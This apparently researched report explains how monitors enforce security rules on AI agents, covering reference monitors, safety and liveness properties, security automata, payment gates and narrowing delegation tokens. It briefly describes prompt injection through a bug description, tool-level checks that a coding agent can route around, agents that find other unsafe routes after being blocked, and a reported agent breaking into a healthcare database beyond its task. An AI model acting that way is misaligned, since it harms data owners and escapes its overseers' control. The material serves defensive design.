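# Deterministic and Probabilistic Enforcement of Security Properties in AI Agent Systems

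## What an agent's monitor does, and what "deterministic" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The model on its own only produces text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting memory. A surrounding program turns the model into an agent. It reads part of the model's output as a request to run a tool (a tool call), runs the tool, and feeds the result back so that the model can choose its next step. Through tool calls, an agent can search a database, send an email, delete a file or pay a bill. It can also delegate by handing part of its task to another agent, which may delegate in turn.

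Much of agent security consists of deciding which of these actions to allow. A monitor, a trusted program outside the model, can sit between the agent and its tools and check each proposed action against a written rule, such as which records the agent may read or how much it may spend. Alternatively, a second model can judge whether the action looks like something the user wanted. The rule gives an exact answer to a narrow question, while a model can judge much broader questions but is sometimes wrong. *Tether* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a command terminal, notes that many production systems already have a second language model review each command before it runs.

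### How an agent comes to take a bad action

The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. Agents read web pages, support tickets, emails and other material that their users did not write, and anyone who can add text to that material can try to steer the agent. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a software-release agent that plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a human's approval and then deploys. If the bug description contains a hidden request to deploy at once, and nothing outside the model checks the order of the steps, the decision rests with the model, which is what the request targets.

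*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a security vendor's preprint, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input became part of a database command. Programmers fixed SQL injection by settling the structure of the command before inserting any input. This works because a database language has a grammar that lets a parser separate command from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear.

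Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines agents on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent can change a record in a way that violates company policy and the tool will still accept the change. Running four exact checks before each change raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini (a small and now old model) on the airline tasks. Almost all of the gain came from the check on whether a cancellation was allowed.

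An agent can also overreach, pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody authorised. In a case that came to light in September 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research broke into a national healthcare database in Australia, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. Paul Cragg of NormCyber, a security company, told ITPro that such systems optimise for finishing the task and do not reliably understand the limits a human employee would take for granted.

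A monitor's verdict does not depend on which of these causes led to an action. A rule against deleting a record blocks the deletion whether the agent was prompted by a stranger's email, misread a policy, or did more than its task required. Likewise, the monitor allows any action the rules permit, whatever its cause.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about legitimate users with hostile intentions, who can already run programs on the machine and whom defenses against outsiders won't stop. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row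 for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson attached three requirements to any mechanism that puts this into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it on every access.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with being capable of proof.

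He applied them to a commercial system of the day, Honeywell's HIS 635 with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when acting on a user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely.

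Many current agents fail in much the same way. Li and colleagues compared agents with operating systems across 116 mechanisms and found only 11 that carry over with their protection intact; 65 were missing. They conclude that rules written into the prompt meet none of the three requirements. A model can disregard such a rule, other text can override it, and nobody can prove in advance how the model will treat it. In experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), they also found access checks inside individual tools instead of around the whole process. A file write that one tool refused could still go through another, so the check could be bypassed, as in GCOS III.

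When the requirements hold, the guarantee is strong. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states it as a theorem. Let σ be the function that takes a proposed action, its parameters and its context (who is asking, in which session, with what data) and returns "allow" or "deny". If σ is implemented correctly, contains no language model and sees every action, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that σ denies. This conclusion follows almost directly from the premises, and the difficulty is in making them true. The theorem also doesn't establish that σ denies the right actions. *Reason Less, Verify More* points out that even when a gate stops a forbidden action, the agent may fail to recover and complete the user's task.

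### What has to be trusted

In computer security, a component is trusted if its failure would break the security guarantee. The monitor's own code is trusted in this sense, and usually other components are too. Anderson also counted any program that the system exempts from the check. The security kernel described in his second volume also includes the control over who can log in, the record of who may do what, and the programs that update that record. All of these depend on the system having identified each user correctly and on the hardware working.

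The list tends to be longer for agents. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that schedule maintenance on industrial machines. Its guarantees assume that an attacker cannot modify the monitor's code, its reference policy, its physical limits, two sets of calibration data, or a trained model that predicts how long a machine will last. Other monitors rely on provenance labels, which record where a piece of data came from and who may receive it. Whatever attaches those labels must then be trusted too, and Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. The written rule must also be trusted, because the monitor will enforce it just as strictly if it is mistaken.

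### Repeatable and exact

Papers on agent security often call such monitors "deterministic". The word covers two properties that don't always occur together. A check is repeatable if the same input always yields the same verdict. It is exact if, for every input, the verdict is correct according to a written rule.

A trained classifier with fixed weights and no random sampling returns the same verdict on the same email every time, even if that verdict is wrong. Repeatability lets engineers reproduce faults and auditors replay decisions, but it does not make errors rarer. It may even help an attacker, since an input that gets past the classifier once will get past it again. A monitor can also use randomness and still be exact. For example, one that searched its list of permitted calls in random order would still reach the right answer every time.

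ConfGuard is deterministic only in the sense that it is repeatable, and it can still make mistakes. It compares each prediction of a machine's remaining life with earlier predictions that it admitted for the same machine. Remaining life, capped at a maximum, never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. Predictions of it fluctuate even when nobody is interfering, so the monitor allows some deviation and passes the case to a human when the deviation exceeds a set tolerance. On 10,196 test windows (short stretches of sensor readings) from C-MAPSS, a data set on turbofan engines, it escalated 2.7% of the clean ones. It reduced a covert attacker's reach on healthy machines from 0.529 to 0.046. Arunkumar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected rate of false alarms, and the proof relies on the algorithm being deterministic. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, 5%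 in this test, and the repeatable procedure keeps within it.

A check is exact only with respect to a particular rule. ConfGuard is exact about whether the deviation exceeds the tolerance, but it can be wrong about whether the sensor readings are genuine, which is what the operator cares about. When a paper calls its monitor deterministic, it helps to identify the rule that the verdicts are supposed to be correct about.

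In this report, an exact check is a test that applies a written rule correctly to every input. A semantic judge is a model or classifier that estimates what a text or an action means, and it is sometimes wrong. Deterministic enforcement relies only on exact checks. Probabilistic enforcement relies on a semantic judge, so it has an error rate even if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. A false acceptance allows an action that the system should block, and a false rejection blocks one that it should allow.

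A monitor labelled "non-LLM", meaning that it contains no large language model, can still rely on a trained model. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a Delegation Authority Service that checks every handover between agents. Patil calls the service non-LLM, and immune to prompt injection because it never treats natural language as instructions. Yet one of its eight components runs a natural language inference model, a trained network that estimates whether one sentence contradicts another. This network will not obey a planted command, but it can misread one, and Patil reports that the intent check on its own misses most attacks worded to sound harmless. A reviewer could read the service's core of about 350 lines of code in an afternoon, but could not establish that the 328-megabyte inference model is correct in the way Anderson had in mind.

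*Tether* deliberately uses one engine to infer what a terminal command means and a separate, formally verified policy to rule on the result. The proof covers only the policy, so if the engine misdescribes the command, the ruling will be correct for that description but may be wrong for the actual command.

### Two questions about one action

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) complain in a workshop paper, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, that the field uses "verified" both to mean that an action would follow the rules and to mean that it would do what the user wanted.

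Rules set limits and lists, such as a budget for payments or the files an agent may open. Whether an action follows them has a yes-or-no answer beforehand, and anyone can confirm it afterwards. Whether an action matches the user's intent can't be confirmed this way, because it depends on the user's state of mind, which no system can observe. Users do give feedback, but it comes late, and the outcome influences it. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want systems to report a plain pass or fail on the rules and, under a separate label, an openly uncertain estimate of intent. They may draw the line a little too sharply. If an agent that was supposed to book a flight empties a savings account, nobody needs access to the user's mind to call that wrong, though most actions that reach a monitor are harder to judge.

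*Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor placed where an agent's effects leave the host machine. It notes that whether an action is legitimate often depends on where data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intent, which a monitor cannot specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action must therefore err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

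### A claim for disability benefit

Patil's worked example illustrates both questions. A citizen asks for a disability benefit. The authority service issues a signed token with a scope, the set of actions an agent may take. An intake agent's scope is {read_records, query_eligibility}, and the token also lists the calls these permissions cover, one to query records and one to check eligibility. To get the citizen's file, the intake agent delegates to a records agent and passes on only {read_records}.

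For the records agent, querying records is within scope and checking eligibility is not. A program can tell whether a call is in scope by looking it up in a list. But the agent could make only permitted queries and still use the answers for demographic profiling, which the citizen never asked for. Patil concedes that a check on calls cannot catch this misuse.

Patil requires seven properties of such a chain of delegation and classes six as deterministic and one, intent preservation, as probabilistic.

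| Property | What it requires | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Permission narrowing ("authority narrowing" in the preprint) | An agent passes on no more permission than it holds | Deterministic |
| Intent preservation | Delegated tasks and actions still serve what the user asked for | Probabilistic |
| Policy preservation | Compliance rules attached to the original request stay in force at every step | Deterministic |
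| Forensic reconstructibility | An auditor can recover, from any action, the whole chain that authorised it | Deterministic |
| Cascade containment | Once the service detects a violation, the number of further unauthorised actions has a bound | Deterministic |
| Scope-action conformance | An agent makes only the calls that its scope covers | Deterministic |
| Output schema conformance | An output has a declared structure and declared types | Deterministic |

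Patil calls the six deterministic properties design guarantees. They hold if the service's code is correct, much as the safety of a typed programming language depends on a correct compiler. The properties also differ in what they achieve. Forensic reconstructibility doesn't block any action and only helps people investigate afterward. Cascade containment begins once the service has detected a violation, so it can be no more reliable than that detection. For tools that the preprint rates as low-risk, such as those that read public data, containment comes only through a later audit, after the agent has acted.

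## Which rules a monitor can enforce by watching actions

Checking whether a call is in scope takes one lookup, regardless of what the agent did earlier. Many other rules depend on the agent's earlier actions. For example, a company might allow an agent to read confidential records and to email customers, but forbid it to email anyone outside the company once it has read a record. Other rules concern what the agent must eventually do, such as close every support ticket it opens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it.

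### Safety and liveness

A run is a finite or infinite sequence of steps, which for an agent are tool calls. A prefix of a run is its first few steps. If an agent searches the tickets, reads a record and sends an email, "search, read" is a prefix of that run. When the agent is about to take a step, the monitor has access only to that step and the prefix of the current run. It has no information about what the agent will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

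It follows that the monitor can only enforce rules that classify each run on its own. It can't let a bad prefix pass in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the run might end there. It must also be able to recognise any violation after finitely many steps. Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. If P(s) means that run s obeys the rule, and s[..i] is the prefix made up of its first i steps, then P is a safety property when

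¬P(s) ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation t, ¬P(s[..i] followed by t).

Every violation of a safety property happens at a specific step, and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Never delete a customer record" is a safety property because the first deletion breaks the rule, whatever the agent does next.

A liveness property is a rule that an agent can still satisfy whatever it has done so far. For example, if the rule is "The agent eventually closes every ticket it opens", the agent could still close all the tickets that are open now, so a monitor never has grounds to step in. Many instructions combine safety and liveness properties. If an agent must pay every invoice from approved suppliers and pay no one else, a monitor can block payments to others but cannot make the agent pay the invoices.

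Some rules are neither, because they do not classify runs one at a time. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends on what the output would have been with a different secret, which is a fact about other runs. Noninterference, a standard definition of secrecy, makes this precise. Schneider points out that monitors meant to stop leaks enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs.

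A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. Suppose an agent must answer each customer within an hour. A violation is visible in a finite prefix as soon as the hour runs out, but the monitor cannot keep time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it observes the failure and the passing time and then blocks the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because the passage of time breaks that rule and the monitor can only observe it.

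Blocking extra actions never breaks a rule that this kind of monitor can enforce, so a monitor that refuses every call satisfies all such rules at once. Enforcing them therefore does not ensure that the agent gets anything done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites an experiment on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This finding comes from a single study, and the survey gives most of the field's main claims its lowest certainty rating.

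### A rule that needs memory

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata. A security automaton is a set of states with transitions between them, and the monitor blocks any step for which the current state has no transition. The rule "no external message after a confidential record has been read" needs only two states, and the monitor starts in the state "nothing read".

| Current state | Agent reads a confidential record | Agent sends an external message | Any other call |
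|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Allow, move to "record read" | Allow, stay | Allow, stay |
| Record read | Allow, stay | Block | Allow, stay |

Here is the automaton at work on five tool calls by a customer-service agent:

| Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the open tickets | Nothing read | Allow | Nothing read |
| 2. Email the customer: "We are looking into it" | Nothing read | Allow | Nothing read |
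| 3. Read the customer's confidential record | Nothing read | Allow | Record read |
| 4. Message a colleague inside the company | Record read | Allow | Record read |
| 5. Email the customer: "We are looking into it" | Record read | Block | Record read |

Calls 2 and 5 are identical, so a check that looks only at the current call must give them the same verdict. It would either block the email that the rule permits or allow the one that it forbids. The automaton distinguishes them with a single bit of memory. The rule is still crude, because it covers the order of events and not the content of the message. The monitor therefore blocks call 5 even though that email contains nothing from the record, which is correct under the written rule but a false rejection given the rule's purpose.

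Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that a sequence of actions is authorised only if each action is authorised and the whole sequence meets a further condition, which can cover ordering, separation of duties and accumulated risk. For example, an institution may let the same person draft a payment instruction in one case and approve a payment in another, but forbid anyone to do both for one payment. Armesto and Kolb add that a supervisor's approval of a whole workflow may authorise steps that would be forbidden outside it. This fits their definition only if the approval also changes which individual steps count as authorised. Their framework is conceptual, and they did not test it on a working system.

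The drafting rule needs more memory than the confidentiality rule because the monitor must store who drafted each pending payment. With delegation, one agent may read the record and another send the email. Two monitors with separate memories would then each see a permitted run, so they must share their state, or a single monitor must see both agents' calls.

The automaton also needs a complete definition of an external message. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send something, some obvious and others hidden deep inside it, and that the rule must cover them all. For an office agent, inviting an outside guest to a meeting or editing a document shared with a client may count as sending an external message.

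Dantas and colleagues report that existing runtime monitors for agents give guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task. The theory doesn't impose this limit, since the two-state automaton above works on a run of any length. It is harder to write a rule that captures what makes a long task go wrong.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change what a program does as well as stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's step or insert one of their own. Their definition of enforcement requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the effect of any run that already obeys the rule.

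An edit automaton can report steps as done while holding them in a buffer, and release them only once they form a sequence that obeys the rule. Database transactions work in a similar way. For example, a rule might require an agent that changes anything to eventually write an audit entry. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding the changes until the agent writes the entry, then releasing everything together.

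Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every "renewal property", as long as doing nothing obeys the rule and an algorithm can decide whether any finite run obeys it. In a renewal property, an endless run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties. The rule about closing tickets is not a renewal property if the agent can have several open at once. An agent might always open a new ticket before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every ticket, but at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never release the buffer.

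This problem disappears if every run is certain to end, because every rule is then a renewal property. A coding agent comes close to meeting this condition when it works on a separate copy of a program and its team merges that copy only after the tests pass.

Buffering fails when a step has to reach the outside world to work. A monitor can hold back a file change and show the agent a private copy in the meantime, but it cannot hold back an email and still get a real reply, or hold back a payment and still get the bank's confirmation number. This is a serious restriction for agents because they choose each step based on the result of the last one.

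### Limits of computation

A monitor must also be able to compute its verdict. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), showed that the class of rules in the original theory was only an upper bound, because it included some that no monitor could enforce. They distinguish two reasons a monitor can fail. It may be unable to observe the events that matter, and then no other monitor with the same view can succeed either. If it can observe them but lacks the computing power to reach a verdict, a different mechanism might succeed. For monitors that can only stop a program, Ligatti and colleagues give the exact condition: the rule must be a safety property, an algorithm must be able to decide whether any finite run obeys it, and a run with no steps must obey it.

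Most rules about tool calls pass this test because the monitor only has to examine the calls so far and the next one. Enforcement is harder when the next call starts another program. Suppose a rule forbids deleting backups and the agent tries to run a script. A monitor that checks only this call must predict what the script will do, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can do that correctly for every script. The monitor can avoid this problem by checking each file operation as the script attempts it, because it then only has to recognise a deletion.

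### Irreversible actions and unlimited data

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that use tools. The running example is an assistant with access to email and payments, which must follow three rules:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

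The monitor, which Ray calls a gate, decides before each action takes effect whether to allow it, block it or substitute another. It bases the decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an email contains personal data. The first theorem assumes that these facts are always correct, as if an oracle supplied them. The gate must be sound against every possible stream of proposals. It must also meet a strict version of transparency, which requires it to let each proposal through immediately and unaltered if the proposals obey the rule.

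Under these assumptions, if at least one run satisfies a rule, a deterministic gate can enforce it if and only if the rule is a safety property and a keyed-counter register automaton can recognise its permitted prefixes. This automaton has a fixed set of states, a fixed number of registers that each store a value, such as the name of the logged-in user, and a separate counter for each key, such as each recipient. A gate that can use any algorithm can enforce somewhat more rules, but each must still be a safety property, and an algorithm with access to the same facts must be able to decide which prefixes the rule permits.

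A gate can enforce any safety property by running the property's automaton alongside the agent and blocking any action that would lead to a forbidden state. Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though every prefix of that run could be extended to a compliant one. Transparency therefore forces the gate to allow every step, and so the entire forbidden run. Letting the gate choose at random does not help.

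The counters let the automaton handle the unlimited data in agents' actions. No fixed list of states could track spending for every possible recipient, but the automaton can start a new counter whenever a new recipient appears. If the daily cap is $500 per recipient and the assistant sends $300 to Ana and $400 to Ben, the gate allows both payments. Another $250 for Ana would bring her total to $550, so the gate blocks it, though it would allow $200. Each recipient has a separate counter for each day, so no counter needs resetting at midnight.

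Irreversible effects rule out the buffering that edit automata rely on. Ray gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must allow or block the payment immediately. Blocking it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed, and the gate can't take the money back if it allows the payment and no confirmation comes. Substituting a different action doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules either. A designer can often avoid the problem by reversing the order, because "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property. Buffering also remains available for reversible actions, such as edits to a draft.

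Soundness holds whatever the agent proposes, even if an attacker controls the agent. The theorem does not cover how a block affects the rest of the task. A blocked agent may retry, give up or look for another way, and Ray uses a separate statistical model for those effects.

### Checking a rule before using it

A monitor can correctly enforce a useless rule, such as one that never forbids anything because it contains a mistake. Whether a program can catch such mistakes in advance depends on how much the rule language can express.

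Ray proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule ever takes effect if rules can use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers that have only two such counters but can carry out any computation, given enough time. No algorithm can decide for every Minsky machine whether it will ever halt. The proof turns any such machine into a rule under which each tool call advances the machine by one step and the call that would make it halt is forbidden. This rule forbids a call if and only if the machine halts, so deciding whether the rule ever takes effect would also decide whether the machine halts. A gate could still enforce the rule, because it only has to compute one step at a time.

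Two budgets that refunds can top up could be counters of this kind, but the proof requires counters with no upper limit. If both budgets had a fixed ceiling, there would be finitely many combinations of balances, and a program could in principle search them all.

Ray also describes a more limited language in which the question can always be answered. Counters may only go up, and each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. What happens to one recipient can't affect the rule for another, and separate parts of a rule can't refer to each other. These limits let the analysis simplify the problem without losing accuracy. With a cap of $500 and amounts in whole dollars, every total above $500 leads to the same verdict, so 502 values cover all cases. Since recipients are independent, the analysis needs to follow only one. The problem is then in PSPACE,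 so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule, although the time may grow exponentially. Enforcing the rule at run time takes much less computation, and the time per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored recipients.

This language can express the daily transfer cap, the revocation rule, and a requirement to log in before gaining access. It can't express "total refunds must never exceed total sales", which compares two counters. These results were proved on paper. Ray also wrote a program to compare the simplified and full models, but it covered only caps of up to three and runs of up to five actions.

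Basin and colleagues had earlier studied whether an algorithm can decide if a monitor could enforce a given rule. An algorithm can do this for rules that a finite automaton can express, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. No algorithm can decide every case for rules that need a context-free grammar, the kind that can describe nested brackets.

### What the monitor has to take from elsewhere

The theorem about gates applies to all three of the assistant's rules, as long as the facts that reach the gate are correct. Some of those facts are harder to supply than others.

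| Rule | What the gate stores | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | The approved list | Whether the email contains personal data |
| Daily cap on transfers to each recipient | One total per recipient and day | The date, from a trusted clock |
| Nothing sent after the user revokes access | One bit | A signal that the user has revoked access |

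A trusted clock can be built with standard engineering. A revocation signal is equally simple if the user presses a button, and Ray models revocation as a definite event of this kind. If the user writes "I'd rather you left my inbox alone from now on", some component has to interpret the sentence before the gate can record the revocation.

Deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning, and Ray assumes that only a fallible judge can do this. The judge gives each email a score, and the gate blocks emails that score above a threshold. Some emails with personal data will score below the threshold, and some without any will score above it. The theorem's guarantee then no longer holds, and the best available substitute is a statistical bound on the risk. The gate can still check exactly whether the recipient is on the list, so the judge's mistakes matter only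 for emails to people who are not on it.

A designer who wants to avoid the judge can replace the question with one that a program can answer exactly. The gate could block any email that contains a value copied from certain fields of the customer database, but it would miss an email that describes a customer's illness in other words. Or it could block all email to anyone not on the approved list. That rule is stricter than the original and would never let an email carry personal data to an unapproved recipient, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering a new customer's first email.

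## Checking that delegated permissions only shrink

A program can usually check whether an agent has passed on more permission than it holds by comparing the two written scopes, without the interpretation needed to judge whether an email contains personal data. In the disability-benefit example, {read_records} is a subset of {read_records, query_eligibility}, so the intake agent's handover to the records agent obeys permission narrowing. The comparison becomes harder, and eventually impossible, as the language for writing scopes becomes more expressive.

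### From request to signed token

Patil's authority service makes this comparison at every handover. When the citizen asks for the benefit, the service issues a root token whose scope depends on the user's role. Each later handover goes as follows:

1. The delegating agent names the agent that should receive the task, the scope it wants to pass on, and the subtask.
2. The service looks up the receiving agent in its registry.
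3. It tests whether the requested scope is a subset of the delegating agent's own. A single permission outside that scope is enough for a refusal.
4. It works out which calls the new scope covers, estimates whether the subtask fits the original request (the one probabilistic step), and confirms that the compliance rules still hold and that the parent token has not expired.
5. If every check passes, the service signs a new token that contains a hash of the parent token.

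The signature is a code that only someone with the service's secret key can compute, so an agent cannot write itself a broader token. The hash is a short fingerprint of the parent token that changes if anyone alters the parent, so an auditor can follow the hashes back to the citizen's request and notice tampering. The narrowing itself depends on step 3 and does not use the hash.

A token stops working at its expiry time, or earlier if the service revokes it. Revoking a token also revokes every token descended from it. For high-risk tools, such as those that delete records or send data outside, the agent needs the service's approval before each call, so revocation takes effect at the next call. For medium-risk tools, such as those that read personal data, agents check for revocation only at fixed intervals and can keep using a revoked token until the next check.

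Short expiry times are a weak substitute. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent that makes 20 calls a second with a 60-second token could make up to 1,200 calls after someone withdraws its permission. If the agent must instead renew its token every 10 calls, it can make at most 10, however fast it runs. Neither method takes back what the agent has already read, and Tallam also asks what should happen to results that other agents have derived from it.

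### Why the whole chain stays within the root's scope

The service compares each token only with its immediate parent, but this is enough to limit the whole chain. Let σ₀ be the scope of the root token and σₖ the scope of the token k handovers later. Then σₖ ⊆ σ₀ for every k.

For k = 0, the two scopes are the same. Suppose the claim holds for some k. The service signs the next token only if σₖ₊₁ ⊆ σₖ. Since σₖ ⊆ σ₀ by assumption, σₖ₊₁ ⊆ σ₀. By induction, the claim holds for chains of any length.

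The proof assumes that tools accept only tokens with the service's signature and that a permission means the same thing throughout the chain. It covers only one chain at a time. An agent that works on two citizens' claims holds two tokens that together permit more than either root does, so it must use the right token for each call.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) replaces the subset test with an intersection. The receiving agent gets only the permissions that its parent holds and its own role includes. If the records agent's role covers reading and updating records, and the intake agent delegating to it can read records and query eligibility, then the records agent may only read records. The intersection is always a subset of the parent's permissions, so no subset test is needed. An overly broad request is granted without the excess permissions instead of failing. This lets work continue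 but may hide a mistake until the agent needs a permission it lacks.

Numerical limits need more care than sets of permissions. Muruaga gives each resource a rating between 0 and 1 for the damage an agent could do with it, and gives each agent a damage budget. An agent can reach a resource only if the rating fits within the agent's remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 0.8 and the parent has used 0.3, leaving 0.5. A sub-agent that started with a fresh budget of 0.8 could reach a resource rated 0.7 that its parent no longer can, even though its list of permissions had not grown. Muruaga's proof that an agent's reach never increases along a chain therefore requires each agent to inherit the amount its parent has already used.

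Limits inherited down a delegation chain apply to each sub-agent separately, so they do not cap what several sub-agents do in total. If an agent with $500 left to spend delegates to ten others, and each starts with that balance, none of them exceeds its parent's limit, but together they could spend $5,000. The sub-agents need to share a single counter that tracks their combined spending.

### From permissions to calls

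A permission such as read_records is only a name until something connects it to the calls an agent can make. Patil's tokens do this with a tool manifest, which lists the API calls (requests from one program to another) that each permission allows. Removing a permission from the scope also removes its calls from the manifest.

| Call | Intake agent | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Query the citizen's records | Allow | Allow |
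| Check eligibility | Allow | Block |
| Send data to an outside address | Block | Block |

In Patil's walkthrough, the records agent tries to send data outside. A proxy between the agents and the APIs blocks the call because the manifest does not list it. The proxy does not need to detect a leak, and it would also block a harmless call that was missing from the manifest.

On Patil's benchmark, this check alone blocked 130 of 150 attacks and none of 366 legitimate scenarios, with a median delay of 0.45 milliseconds. The other 20 attacks used permitted calls to produce harmful output. The 87% success rate depends mostly on the mix of attacks Patil chose to write. If every attack had used only permitted calls, the check would have blocked none of them, even though it was working as designed.

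### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

A central service monitors every handover, but it must be online for each one, and the guarantees fail if someone compromises it. The holder of an attenuable token can create a narrower version without contacting anyone. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a design based on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

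Their example is a storage service that keeps data in numbered chunks. The service has a secret key K and issues a token, called a macaroon, which the holders then narrow twice:

- The service picks a random number N, computes s₀ = HMAC(K, N), and gives the first holder N and s₀. This macaroon allows full access.
- The first holder restricts it to chunks 100 to 500 by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}"). The second holder receives N, the condition and s₁, but never sees s₀.
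- The second holder makes it read-only by computing s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read") and passes on N, both conditions and s₂.

When a request arrives, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request meets both conditions. The third holder cannot remove the read-only condition, because that would require s₁, which nobody can recover from s₂.

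A macaroon with conditions C₁ to Cₙ permits a request only if C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ is true, so adding another condition can only remove requests from the permitted set. No step compares one scope with another.

Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it unless a condition ties it to a particular device or user. Conditions can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the macaroon. Only the service that issued the macaroon can verify it, because verification requires K. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older systems with public-key certificates could express as much, and that macaroons improve on them only in efficiency and ease of adoption.

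Biscuit, an open-source token format, uses public-key signatures, so any program with the issuer's public key can verify a token. The first block lists rights, and holders can append blocks of further checks. In the documentation's example, a token starts with rights to read and write file 1, read file 2 and write file 3. A holder then appends a check that the request must be to read file 1, so the new token allows only that request.

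Holders can append whatever they like, including a block that claims a new right. Biscuit evaluates the verifier's policies against the first block, so a right claimed in a later block has no effect. Software built on Biscuit can lose this protection if it interprets the blocks in its own way. ArdurAI's *ADR 017 Biscuit attenuation narrowing semantics*, a small project's design record, describes a change that makes blocks that widen permission fail verification "instead of silently succeeding". Before the change, the project relied on the helper function that created the narrower tokens, which doesn't restrict tokens created without it.

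Biscuit tokens can carry an expiry date, but revoking one before then requires a list kept outside the token. *Token attenuation*, documentation from the hosting company Clever Cloud, gives an example in which the first block grants administrator rights over a whole messaging cluster and the second restricts them to one customer's area. Each block has its own revocation identifier, so an operator can cancel the customer's token without cancelling the administrator's. Tallam describes a proposal by Prakash for agent tokens that uses Biscuit for delegation over several steps, with a verification time of 0.049 milliseconds.

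### When comparing scopes is hard

Patil's subset test checks whether the parent's scope permits every action that the child's does. For finite lists, a program looks up each item of the child's list in the parent's. The test takes more computation when scopes contain patterns, which can match infinitely many actions.

The check is still easy when each scope is a single prefix, such as "every address that begins with `/api/records/`", because the program only has to test whether the child's prefix begins with the parent's. Full regular expressions, which also allow choice and repetition anywhere in the pattern, make the problem PSPACE-complete. The standard method turns the parent's pattern into a machine that reads a string one character at a time, then looks for a string that the child's pattern accepts and the machine rejects. That machine can be far larger than the pattern. For example,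 the pattern "the twentieth character from the end is *a*" is short, but over a two-letter alphabet its machine needs a separate state for each possible sequence of the last twenty characters, which is 2²⁰ states, or just over a million.

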